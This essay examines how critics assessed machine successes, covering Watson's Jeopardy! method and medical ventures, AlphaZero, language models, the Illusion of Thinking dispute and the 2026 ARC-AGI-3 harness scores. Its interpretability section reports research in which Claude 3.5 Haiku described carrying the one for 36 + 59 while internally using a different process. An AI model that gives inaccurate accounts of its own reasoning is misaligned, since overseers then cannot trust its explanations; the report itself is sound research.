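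Other scorers checked places and dates. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. Thoreau was born in 1817, so the date scorer ruled him out.

The software then merged candidates that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined their scores. The team ran the system on old clues with known answers and used machine learning to decide how much each score should count. The software used these weights to give each candidate a single confidence value, an estimate of the probability that it was right.

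The clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country" illustrates the calculation. Ferrucci and colleagues report that simple search favoured Bolivia, because the news often covered its border dispute with Chile, while Watson correctly ranked Argentina higher. The numbers in this table are invented, and the real system used many more scores.

| Evidence (invented scores) | Weight | Argentina | Bolivia |
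|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Support in passages | 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Popularity | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Weighted sum | | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Confidence | | 75% | 23% |

Argentina's weighted sum is 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.6. The example converts a sum *s* into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(3.5 − s)), which gives 50 percent when the sum is 3.5. Argentina's sum is higher than that, so if the threshold for pressing the button is 50 percent, the machine presses it and answers "Argentina". With weights of 1, 1 and 4, Bolivia would have scored 3.8 and Argentina 3.6, so a system that had learned to rely on popularity would have given the wrong answer from the same evidence.

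A 50 percent confidence threshold for answering makes sense if a player considers only the clue at hand, because a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. At 75 percent confidence, answering a $1,000 clue is worth $500 on average. Watson's strategy also accounted for the state of the game, and it used different trained models for different kinds of clue. Viewers could follow part of the process because the programme displayed Watson's three leading candidates and its confidence in each. Lieberman (2011), in *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2*, welcomed the display for showing the range of answers the machine was considering.

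### How often it was right

The team measured both the share of clues a system attempts and its *precision*, the share of those attempts that are correct. Suppose a system can answer 40 out of 100 clues correctly. If it can identify which ones, it can attempt 50 and get 40 right, a precision of 80 percent. If it can't, its precision will be about 40 percent however few it attempts. Good confidence estimates can therefore double a system's precision without giving it any new facts.

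Ferrucci and colleagues compared successive systems with the winners of nearly 2,000 past games:

| System or player | Clues attempted | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, IBM's earlier system | 100% | 13% |
| PIQUANT, on the clues it was surest of | 5% | 47% |
| DeepQA, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| DeepQA, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical human winners | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings in 2004 | 62% | 92% |

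Four people had worked on PIQUANT for six years, and it was among the best question-answering systems of its time. Engineers spent only four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!*, so its score is a rough baseline. The 2010 version of DeepQA would have answered about 60 of every 100 clues correctly, compared with about 57 for Jennings during his winning streak. But Jennings could answer only when he buzzed in first, while DeepQA's developers tested it without opponents. They kept improving the system until the match, so the version that played in January 2011 may have done better.

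Early versions of Watson took two hours to answer one clue on a single processor. The engineers spread the work over 2,500 processor cores, which cut the time to between three and five seconds. By 2010, Watson was winning 64 percent of its practice games against former contestants.

The method also worked on other factual questions. In 2008, the team tried DeepQA on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference, which evaluates question-answering systems. It got about 35 percent right at first, and over 60 percent after engineers spent a few weeks adding components and retraining the weights. PIQUANT, which IBM had built mainly for those questions, scored below 50 percent.

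### What the buzzer contributed

Watson's speed on the button made its victory look larger. Aaronson (2011) complained that nobody needed another demonstration that computers react faster than people. When a PBS viewer asked a similar question, Ferrucci replied that speed helped only if Watson could compute an answer and a reliable confidence before the button became active. He added that a person who anticipated the light could still beat Watson, and that Jennings had dominated the button in many of his wins. Rutter told Markoff that he had beaten Watson to the button a couple of times.

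Watson needed precision as well as speed. A machine that always buzzed first but had PIQUANT's overall precision of 13 percent would lose an average of $740 on each $1,000 clue. With 85 percent precision, it would gain $700. But Jennings's remark about the fastest thumb applies when all three players know most of the answers. Watson's score, more than three times that of either opponent, is therefore weak evidence of how many more answers it knew, if it knew more at all.

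The comparison would have been fairer if all three players had written down their answers to every clue. Final Jeopardy, the last clue of each game, works this way. In the first game, Jennings and Rutter both got it right and Watson got it wrong.

### Toronto

In the category "U.S. Cities", the clue described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. The answer is Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway. Watson answered "Toronto", followed by five question marks.

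Ferrucci told PBS viewers that Watson's confidence was 14 percent in Toronto and 11 percent in Chicago. eWeek's *IBM’s Watson Wins in Jeopardy, Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*, drawing on his post on an IBM blog, gives a figure of about 30 percent. With either figure, Watson probably would not have buzzed in on an ordinary clue, but every player has to answer in Final Jeopardy. Watson lost only $947. Players bet before they see the clue, so the small bet does not reflect low confidence in the answer. Ferrucci explained that Watson was already ahead, with another game to play, and bet to protect its lead.

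The mistake came partly from Watson having correctly learned that the category was weak evidence about the answer. In earlier games, clues in the category "U.S. Cities" had answers such as shuffleboard, the Erie Canal and the Emerald City. The clue itself did not mention a U.S. city. Watson also found more evidence about World War II connected with Toronto's Lester Pearson airport. Ferrucci suggested on the IBM blog that several American towns called Toronto, and the Canadian city's baseball team in the American League, may also have contributed to the error. When the team reworded the clue to begin "This U.S. city", Chicago came first, with higher confidence.

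The New Atlantis (2011) adds that no word in the clue is strongly and specifically associated with Chicago, so searching for its words would not bring up the city. It also points out that anyone who knows about Toronto's airports knows that Toronto is not in the United States. Watson had this information too, but gave it too little weight.

In *Watson Still Can't Think* (2011), the philosophers Sean Kelly of Harvard and Hubert Dreyfus of Berkeley argued that Watson did not understand relevance. A person sees at once that the mismatch between the category "U.S. Cities" and the answer "Erie Canal" does not rule that answer out, but that the mismatch with "Toronto" does. Watson had learned only that such mismatches are common. Kelly and Dreyfus concluded that "Past frequency is simply no guide to relevance", and that things are relevant to people because things matter to them, whereas nothing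 matters to a computer.

Watson's critics were right about what it missed, but its failure does not show that a machine must care about the outcome to avoid the mistake. The Erie Canal clue was that Rochester grew because of its location on "this", so a player can tell that the answer is not a city. In the airport clue, only "its" refers to the answer, so a player needs the category to know what kind of thing to look for. Watson failed to make this distinction, but a system could learn that the category matters more when the clue doesn't indicate the kind of answer.

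### What each critic denied

John Searle repeated his Chinese room argument in the Wall Street Journal under the headline "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'". In the passages Warthen quotes in *Just FYI*, Searle wrote that Watson "understands nothing". DeepQA's design gives this argument no particular support, because Searle would have reached the same conclusion about any digital computer, however good its answers were.

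Kelly and Dreyfus quote Stanley Fish, a literary scholar who wrote for the New York Times, as saying that Watson "does not come within a million miles" of replicating everyday human achievements. According to the literary website Full Stop, his reason was that AI relies on rules it cannot bend. Readers objected that AI had moved on from hand-written rules, and Kelly and Dreyfus agreed that this made the old arguments out of date. Watson's handling of puns and ambiguity impressed them, but they judged that matching without a sense of relevance was "barely any kind of intelligence at all".

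Fish was right that Watson's abilities fell far short of a person's. Watson could not see or hear, and it could only answer quiz clues one at a time. His reason was weaker, because Watson did not apply one fixed rule to each category. When the category, a date and a passage supported different answers, it used learned weights to choose among them. It gave the category so little weight that it answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities".

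The novelist Richard Powers, who is sometimes counted among the critics, asked in the New York Times before the match whether Watson really answers questions or only notices statistical correlations, a question he said its design "raises" (Powers 2011). He did not deny that it had knowledge. He thought building it had helped to explore what people mean by knowing, and pointed out that nobody knows how Jennings and Rutter solve puns and retrieve obscure facts within a few seconds. McDermott had made much the same point about Kasparov.

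Three years later, New Hampshire Public Radio's *Artificial Intelligence, Really, Is Pseudo-Intelligence* (2014) made the denial that Powers had only raised as a possibility. It claimed that Watson had answered no questions at all, and that people were using Watson as they use a clock, which keeps time without knowing what time it is. The comparison fits Watson's lack of interest in the game. But a clock does the same thing whatever anyone wants to know, while Watson had to interpret each clue and select a different answer.

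Hofstadter denied that Watson was intelligent and also objected to it as science. In James Somers's profile of him in *The Atlantic* in November 2013, he said that Deep Blue's skill at chess gives no insight into how people play. He recalled that even as a young researcher he had wanted no part in "passing off some fancy program's behavior for intelligence". Ferrucci, interviewed for the same profile, called Hofstadter's work inspiring but said that he wanted to build systems that do something. He told Somers that his team had not set out to model human cognition, as *Is Machine Learning a Trick, or is Learning Trickier than We Think?* (2013) also notes.

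Watson's chief engineer and its best-known critic thus agreed that it did not think as people do. Its errors, of a kind people rarely make, support this view. Jennings said that the machine seemed to be doing what a good player does but was doing something different, and that "every so often you see the cracks". In MIT Technology Review's *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011), Boris Katz, an MIT researcher who had built question-answering systems himself, drew the same lesson from the Toronto answer. But a system can differ from people without being unintelligent, a point already raised in the dispute over Deep Blue.

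### Whether Watson looked up its answers

In February 2014, Hofstadter told *Popular Mechanics* that Watson was "basically a text search algorithm connected to a database", like Google search (Business Insider, *A Brilliant Scientist Would Like To Remind You That Watson And Siri*, 2014). In a longer extract on Durusau's blog, he called Watson clever and impressive but "absolutely vacuous", because it found text without understanding it.

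IBM's engineers had tested machines much like the one Hofstadter described. One baseline system used only text search. It took the words of the clue as its query, the titles of the documents it found as candidate answers, and the search engine's scores as confidence. Another searched a database for things related to those named in the clue. The text-search system could find answers to more of the clues, but its confidence scores hardly separated good answers from bad ones. The database system's confidence was more reliable, but only on the small share of clues it could interpret. Neither could have played at a champion's level. Katz thought the most important part of Watson's design was its ability to compare the merits of many candidates, which these systems lacked.

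Looking something up strictly means going to a known place and reading off an answer, as with a telephone number. Ferrucci and colleagues report that Watson could do this with its databases for fewer than 2 percent of clues. For the rest, it had to generate search queries and then choose among many conflicting results.

Some answers were not in any document. One practice clue described a film about a typical day in the life of the Beatles that included running from bloodthirsty zombie fans. The answer, "A Hard Day's Night of the Living Dead", joins two film titles that share the word "Night". To produce it, a system has to find each title separately and then combine them. Block's imaginary machine would have stored the whole answer because a programmer had anticipated that exact clue. Nobody had prepared Watson's answers this way, although people had written the facts it used.

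"Statistical" describes Watson better than "lookup" does, because its weights came from patterns in past clues and its confidence was an estimate of probability. But Kelly and Dreyfus exaggerated when they wrote that Watson only measured statistical frequencies. The scorer that ruled out Thoreau compared two dates, and the one that chose Nixon over Ford compared who did what to whom. Engineers wrote these simple inferences or based them on their analysis of grammar, and Watson used statistics to set how much weight each one got.

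Watson's methods did not amount to deep reasoning. An article in Scientific American compared Watson with HALO, an earlier project that taught a computer enough chemistry to reason about it. HALO would assume that water freezes at 0 °C, while Watson could find this fact but "could draw no conclusions from it". The date scorer shows that this claim is too strong, and Ferrucci told PBS that Watson used basic rules of deduction and had learned generalisations such as "inventors patent inventions". But he said that answering "how" and "why" questions might require knowledge that is much harder for a machine to learn from text. HALO had such knowledge in one small area because people had entered it by hand, at great expense.

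People who learn how Watson worked have good reason to withdraw some of the credit its quiz answers earned. Nothing in its design suggests that it could explain a disease it had correctly named or reason about a patient, though a viewer might have assumed so. The design does support crediting Watson with interpreting difficult clues and judging which answer the evidence favoured, at about the level of a champion.

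### From "doesn't think" to "cognitive"

In 1997, IBM told the public that Deep Blue did not use AI and did not think. After 2011, it promoted Watson as the start of an age of "cognitive" computing. The London Review of Books' *The Robots Are Coming* lists a 2013 book, *Smart Machines: IBM's Watson and the Era of Cognitive Computing*, by John Kelly, then the head of IBM Research, and Steve Hamm.

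IBM sometimes explained the word "cognitive" in modest terms, even though it suggests a mind. In WGBH's *What Machines Can Learn From People And We Can Learn From Them* (2015), an interviewee speaking for the Watson project said that cognitive systems were not meant simply to recreate human decision processes. The interviewee called value judgements, common sense and new forms of art "uniquely human". Fish had written something similar to deny the product's importance, whereas the interviewee was describing its purpose.

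The two machines did not differ enough to justify so large a change of language. Both generated many possibilities, scored them by weighted features and picked the best. Watson made real advances by learning its weights from examples and working with ordinary language, but Ferrucci did not claim that it thought as people do. One explanation for the change is that IBM had something different to sell. After *Jeopardy!*, it wanted to sell the question-answering software as well as the computer that ran it, and a customer will pay more for advice from something that understands. This is a guess about motives, like the earlier ones about 1997, but it fits both cases.

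### Watson in medicine

IBM intended Watson for medicine from early on. Ferrucci and colleagues listed healthcare among its business uses in their 2010 slides. The day after the last programme, IBM was due to announce a "physician's assistant" with Columbia University and the University of Maryland. It was also working with Nuance Communications to add speech recognition to the assistant, and Markoff reported that the service might be ready in as little as 18 months.

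Markoff took one of Watson's correct answers, "narcolepsy", as a sign of its skill at medical diagnosis. The clue asked for a sleep disorder that can make people nod off while standing. This is close to a dictionary definition, and the clue's writer included only relevant details. A patient's record contains hundreds of details, some wrong and most unimportant, and nobody has marked the ones that matter.

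About two years after the match, an interview in Scientific American described Watson as having "ingested" much of the world's medical information. It was in the final stages of learning the details of cancer and was working on leukaemia with specialists at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The trainers gave it difficult cases with known treatments and outcomes, and compared its suggestions with what had happened.

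MD Anderson started this project, the Oncology Expert Advisor, in 2012 and stopped it in 2016 without having put the system into regular use with patients. In a November 2016 review, auditors for the University of Texas System, which includes MD Anderson, found that the hospital had paid outside companies $62.1 million for the project, including $39.2 million to IBM.

A separate product, Watson for Oncology, recommended cancer treatments. IBM developed it with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and sold it to hospitals in several countries. In a study at Manipal Hospitals in India, its recommendations agreed with those of the specialists there in 93 percent of 638 breast cancer cases. But agreement with specialists does not show that patients did better, and a hospital that already has good specialists gains little from a system that agrees with them.

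In 2017 and 2018, the health news organisation STAT published two investigations of Watson for Oncology. The second drew on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. It also reported that the system's trainers had relied on a small number of invented patients and on the preferences of a few Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors.

IBM had spent about $4 billion on companies that held medical data and images, including $2.6 billion for Truven Health Analytics in 2016. In January 2022, it agreed to sell the data and analytics products of its Watson Health business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. The companies did not disclose the price, but Bloomberg reported that it was more than $1 billion.

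This outcome was easier to predict from the deflating description of Watson than from its promotion. If Watson found answers by weighing patterns in text, with weights fitted to many questions that had one agreed answer, it should do worse where such questions are scarce and specialists disagree. *Jeopardy!* had thousands of old clues with checked answers, and adapting DeepQA to another set of factual questions took weeks, but cancer treatment had no comparable supply of questions. Kelly and Dreyfus's complaint about relevance also applies, since a treatment that suits most patients with a disease can be dangerous for one who has a particular complication.

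This record doesn't support Searle's argument, because the argument is equally compatible with Watson succeeding in medicine. The useful predictions came from asking what Watson's method needed in order to work, and anyone can ask that without deciding whether Watson understood anything.

Even those predictions came true partly for reasons unrelated to the method. The Texas auditors criticised how MD Anderson had awarded and managed its contracts, and stated that they were not judging the technology. The hospital also changed its electronic records system during the project, and the adviser did not work with the new one. The people who built Watson for Oncology chose to train it on invented patients, which would have hurt a better method too. IBM also put the name "Watson" on products that differed greatly from the quiz machine, so their failures are not all failures of DeepQA. Much of what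 IBM sold in 2022 had come from companies it had bought, so the price is weak evidence about the technology that won *Jeopardy!*.

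## From mere computation to always narrow

Watson's poor record in medicine fitted a forecast people had been making since Deep Blue, that machines would keep beating people at one task after another but no single machine would ever do many. The claim that a machine only computes cannot support this forecast, since it would be just as true of a general machine. The people who argued most carefully for the forecast relied instead on the amount of work that had gone into a single game.

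### The argument from single-purpose engineering

Their argument has four steps:

1. Engineers won each landmark with a system they had built for one task.
2. Work of that kind does not carry over to other tasks.
3. So later successes will be narrow too.
4. A general system therefore needs a different kind of discovery, and none is in sight.

The best-known version is *The Singularity Isn't Near*, by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist at Allen's company Vulcan. MIT Technology Review published it in October 2011, eight months after Watson's victory. It replied to Ray Kurzweil, who expected a *singularity* by about 2045, when machines would surpass all human abilities and nobody could predict what came next. Allen and Greaves praised Watson but wrote that AI systems had always been brittle and often gave nonsensical answers outside their special areas. As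 examples, they said that an excellent chess program could not use its skill to play other games, and that the best medical diagnosis programs contained immensely detailed knowledge of the body but could not work out that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance.

To solve this, they wrote, "it isn't enough to just run today's software faster" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2015). They thought better software would have to come from science, because "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software" for a singularity (reprinted in *Existential risk from AI*). They also described a *complexity brake*: the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step, so progress slows.

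AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, an analysis by a group that studies AI forecasts, identifies three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts objected that their evidence was only qualitative, so even if progress is slow and there is far to go, it can't show whether researchers will miss a particular date. A week after Allen and Greaves's essay appeared, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil Responds* that Allen seemed not to have read the book he was criticising.

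Oren Etzioni made a similar case in December 2014, in reply to warnings about AI from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. He headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Allen had founded, so the two essays are not fully independent. His main argument concerned control, but he also said that the field was at a very early stage. His evidence, quoted in University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), was that programs of the time could not read elementary school textbooks or pass science tests for fourth-graders, aged nine or ten.

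This was accurate in 2014. Etzioni's institute soon tested it with a contest for programs that answered multiple-choice science questions for eighth-graders. Several hundred teams took part, and when the contest closed in early 2016, the best program had answered 59.3 percent of the questions correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

Researchers had also tried to build general programs directly. IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules* describes contests, held since 2005, in which programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and have five or ten minutes to analyse it before play begins. Michael Genesereth, a Stanford computer scientist, said that specialised game programs raise the question of whether the intelligence is in the program that follows a recipe or in the programmer who invented it. The programs in these contests could play many games, but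 they were much weaker than programs built for a single game.

### What the record of landmarks left out

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the work does not carry over to other problems, because a narrow product can be built on a method with wider uses. Deep Blue's chips could only play chess, but alpha-beta search works for any two-player game in which both sides see everything and a program can score the positions. Hidden Markov models, used in speech recognition, also helped biologists find genes in DNA. IBM's engineers adapted DeepQA to a different set of factual questions within weeks.

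By the time Etzioni wrote, there was more direct evidence. In December 2013, the company DeepMind described a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Its engineers used the same design and learning method for every game. The program outperformed earlier programs on six of the games and a human expert on three.

The following year, Ali Sharif Razavian and colleagues published *CNN Features off-the-shelf*. They took a neural network that other researchers had trained to sort photographs into categories and used what it had learned for other jobs, such as telling bird species apart and finding pictures of the same building. The Atari work had reused a method, whereas this work reused a learned skill. With only a simple classifier added, the network beat most of the systems that specialists had tuned for each job.

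The list of famous successes hid much of this, partly because a public contest tests one skill. The events people remembered as landmarks were therefore almost bound to feature single-purpose systems.

The label "AI" came to cover fewer techniques, as McCorduck had described, and this biased the record further. Researchers at Stanford Research Institute devised the search method A* in 1968 to plan routes for a robot called Shakey. Programmers now use it in video games and route planning, and few people call it AI. If researchers develop 20 techniques, eight prove useful in many fields, and people then stop calling those eight AI, the 12 still called AI will all be failures or good for one purpose only. Someone who surveys those 12 will conclude that AI never generalises, even though eight of the original 20 did.

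This selection argument corrects only the premise about methods. Allen and Greaves were right about systems, because no program in 2014, whatever people called it, could hold a conversation, write software and solve mathematical problems.

Their argument was weaker where they assumed that a discovery not yet made was far off. People can rarely predict a discovery, so failing to foresee one is little evidence of when it will come. In 2017, only six years after the essay, researchers at Google published the *transformer*, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models.

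Ben Goertzel, who worked on general AI, shared the low opinion of Watson but rejected the forecast. In *Watson*, a 2011 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he wrote that he thought the machine was a lot closer to a supercharged search engine than to a "prototype robot overlord". Yet he expected its technologies to contribute to human-level systems when they arrived.

### AlphaZero

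In December 2017, DeepMind answered the complaint that chess programs cannot play other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a single algorithm that learned chess, go and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver and his colleagues agreed with Allen and Greaves that earlier chess programs, including Deep Blue, would take a great deal of work to apply to other problems.

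AlphaZero replaces the hand-written evaluation function with a neural network. The network takes a position *s* and outputs **p**, a probability for each legal move, and *v*, an estimate of the result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. A search then follows many continuations, favouring moves that have a high probability in **p**, have led to good positions, and have not yet been tried often. The share of visits each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, **π**, which is usually better than **p** because the search has looked ahead.

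The program plays both sides of a game this way. When the game ends with a result *z*, training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

Suppose the network rated a position at 0.2 and the player to move went on to win. The first term is then (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and training pushes the estimate up. Suppose the network also gave two moves a probability of 0.5 each, while the search assigned them 0.8 and 0.2. The second term is then 0.69, and it would fall to 0.50 if the network matched the search. The network therefore learns to predict the search's result without looking ahead, which makes the next search better. The last term discourages very large weights.

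AlphaZero began with random weights and saw no human games. Training took 700,000 steps, each with a batch of 4,096 positions. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. It then played 100 games against a leading program for each game, with one minute a move:

| Game | Overtook during training | Opponent in the match | Won | Drawn | Lost |
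|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, after 4 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo, in under 2 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3 days' training) | 60 | – | 40 |

Quanta Magazine (2018) reports that AlphaGo Zero had already beaten AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none.

Some chess programmers complained that a fixed minute per move and limited memory had handicapped Stockfish. For a later paper in *Science*, DeepMind gave Stockfish more memory and normal tournament time. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, so the earlier result did not depend on the handicap.

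AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining far fewer positions, 80,000 a second against Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues called this arguably a more "human-like" approach and credited it to Shannon, who had preferred selective programs. The approach also addressed part of McCarthy's complaint about wasteful search.

For each game, people still gave AlphaZero the rules and a way of encoding the board and moves, and they scaled the amount of random exploration to the number of legal moves. They also trained a separate copy for each game. The copy that had mastered chess could not play go, so each trained copy was still narrow.

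*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book about AI risk, treats generality as a matter of degree and ranks AlphaGo's algorithms as more general than Deep Blue. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong, which earlier general game-players had not managed. AlphaZero played chess, shogi and go, which pose different and difficult problems. Shogi has about 10⁷¹ possible positions, compared with 10⁴⁷ for chess, and every attempt to write down go's principles by hand had failed.

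AlphaZero showed that engineers can learn something about one game from winning at another. But unlike most other activities, the three games it played (chess, shogi and Go) have exact rules and a clear result, and a computer can play millions of games against itself.

### "Just predicting the next word"

Language models are a harder case for the forecast, because one trained network deals with many subjects. Critics often say such a model is "just predicting the next word", which describes its first stage of training fairly well. Engineers split text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and the network gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "water freezes at zero degrees Celsius" and the network gave "Celsius" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At 0.9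 it would be 0.11. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss over trillions of tokens.

The phrase describes what training rewards but doesn't specify what the network learned to earn it. AlphaZero's training also only reduced a number, and nobody can tell from the formula whether it learned to keep its king safe. The phrase is also now incomplete, because developers train models further on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, though the models still produce their answers one token at a time.

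In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the example of a detective novel that ends with "the murderer is" followed by a name. A model would predict the name best by working out who did it. The example shows that prediction can require reasoning, but not that a given network reasons, because shallow patterns might be enough to predict most text, and few texts end by naming a murderer.

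The best-known sceptical description comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The paper defines a *stochastic parrot* as a system that stitches together pieces of language it has seen, using information about how they combine, "without any reference to meaning". Most of the paper is about other matters, such as the energy used in training and the prejudices in the training text. It does not predict that language models will stay narrow, though people have used its title to make that claim.

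Bender had taken a more testable position a year earlier in *Climbing towards NLU*, written with Alexander Koller. They imagined a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of the two people. Then the other person reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't help. Bender and Koller concluded that no system can learn meaning from the form of language alone.

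Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", a model trained only on text. OpenAI published results for its successor, GPT-3, in the same year as their paper. After seeing worked examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in its test right, although it had learned only by predicting text. It got only about 9 percent of five-digit additions right, so it had not learned the full procedure that children learn. Bender and Koller can still say that a model adds without understanding numbers, but their prediction about what such models could do failed almost immediately.

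### What researchers found inside the networks

Researchers in the field of *interpretability* examine a network's internal activity directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied one of its own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Before the model answered "Austin", patterns of activity that represented Texas appeared. When the researchers replaced these with the patterns for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used the state as an intermediate step, which it would not need if it were only recalling a stored link between "Dallas" and "Austin".

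The researchers also gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended with "grab it". A pattern for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, and the line ended with that word. When they suppressed the pattern, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". The model had learned by predicting one token at a time, yet it had settled on a word several tokens ahead and written towards it.

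For the sum 36 + 59, the same team found two processes running in parallel, one estimating the approximate total and the other working out the last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model gave a reply that described the school method of carrying the one. So it had neither memorised the sum nor used the method it described. Anthropic was studying its own product, and its method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. But when the team made changes inside the network, the model's answers changed as the explanation predicted, which is better evidence than a plausible story about the output.

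*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports a contrary result. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' paths well. To see whether it had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity, they trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. It had not learned such a law. The equation that best fitted its answers made no physical sense and changed from one set of solar systems to another. A network can therefore predict well using either a general rule or a collection of shortcuts, and researchers have to examine each case to find out which it has learned.

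### *The Illusion of Thinking*

The most widely discussed attempt to play down the abilities of newer models was Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, using four puzzles that could be made harder in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

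On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain level of difficulty, both kinds failed completely, and the reasoning models began to write less even though they had space left. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The researchers took these results as a sign that the models did not reason in a general way.

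Alex Lawsen, a researcher at a philanthropic foundation, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed an AI model as his co-author. He noted that some of the harder river-crossing puzzles, in which a boat of limited size carries a group across, had no solution, but the test counted the models as wrong for failing to solve them. He also argued that the long Hanoi solutions did not fit within the models' output limit, and that models could easily solve the 15-disc version if allowed to write a short program that prints the moves. Lawsen later said he had meant the paper partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

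His point about the impossible puzzles is decisive for them, but the one about length works only for tall stacks. The models had up to 64,000 tokens. If a move takes about ten tokens, and the model writes the whole solution once while reasoning and once in its answer, 11 discs need about 41,000 tokens, which is within the limit. Accuracy had already collapsed at around ten discs. Shojaee and colleagues had found a real weakness, since the models went wrong partway through long mechanical procedures. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves, and would write a program if they could. This kind of weakness limits how reliable a model is, but it is little evidence of how many subjects the model can handle.

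### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A dispute in September 2026 raised the old question of what deserves the credit for a machine's success. It concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize foundation that tests how well a system learns something unfamiliar. Players get no instructions and must learn each game's rules and goal by playing it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 percent in one set-up and 99.9 percent in another.

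The model was the same, but it ran in a different *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it sees, which tools it has and what it remembers between requests. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed, keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the record of a game when it gets too long.

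OpenAI had complained about this in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. As a result, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game afresh at every turn. With both problems fixed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 percent. People can complete every game, but the score also depends on how few actions they use.

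Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and admitted that TNW had made the same mistake. Astra's best score on that harness was 62.7 percent. TNW also noted that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting turned off, 34 points more than its best Standard result.

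Both the model and the harness mattered. Sol and Astra used the same Standard harness, so it cannot explain the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. The further rise to 99.9 percent needed the Provider Adapter, but according to ARC Prize, that harness contains no knowledge of the games. It returns to the model what the model has already worked out. Kasparov would have played worse if someone had wiped his memory after every move, but nobody would say that his memory won his games for him. Deep Blue's opening book was different, because people had put the moves into it.

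TNW was still right that the model and the software around it achieved the 99.9 percent score together, and that someone who buys access to only the model may not get the same result. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, and the higher one shows what a developer can achieve with Astra.

Other harnesses make the credit harder to assign. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2 percent to clearing every level in a harness that Nvidia built. To judge that result, one would have to know what Nvidia's engineers put into the harness. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols. Astra wrote these tools during the game, which makes Genesereth's question harder to answer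 than if engineers had written them.

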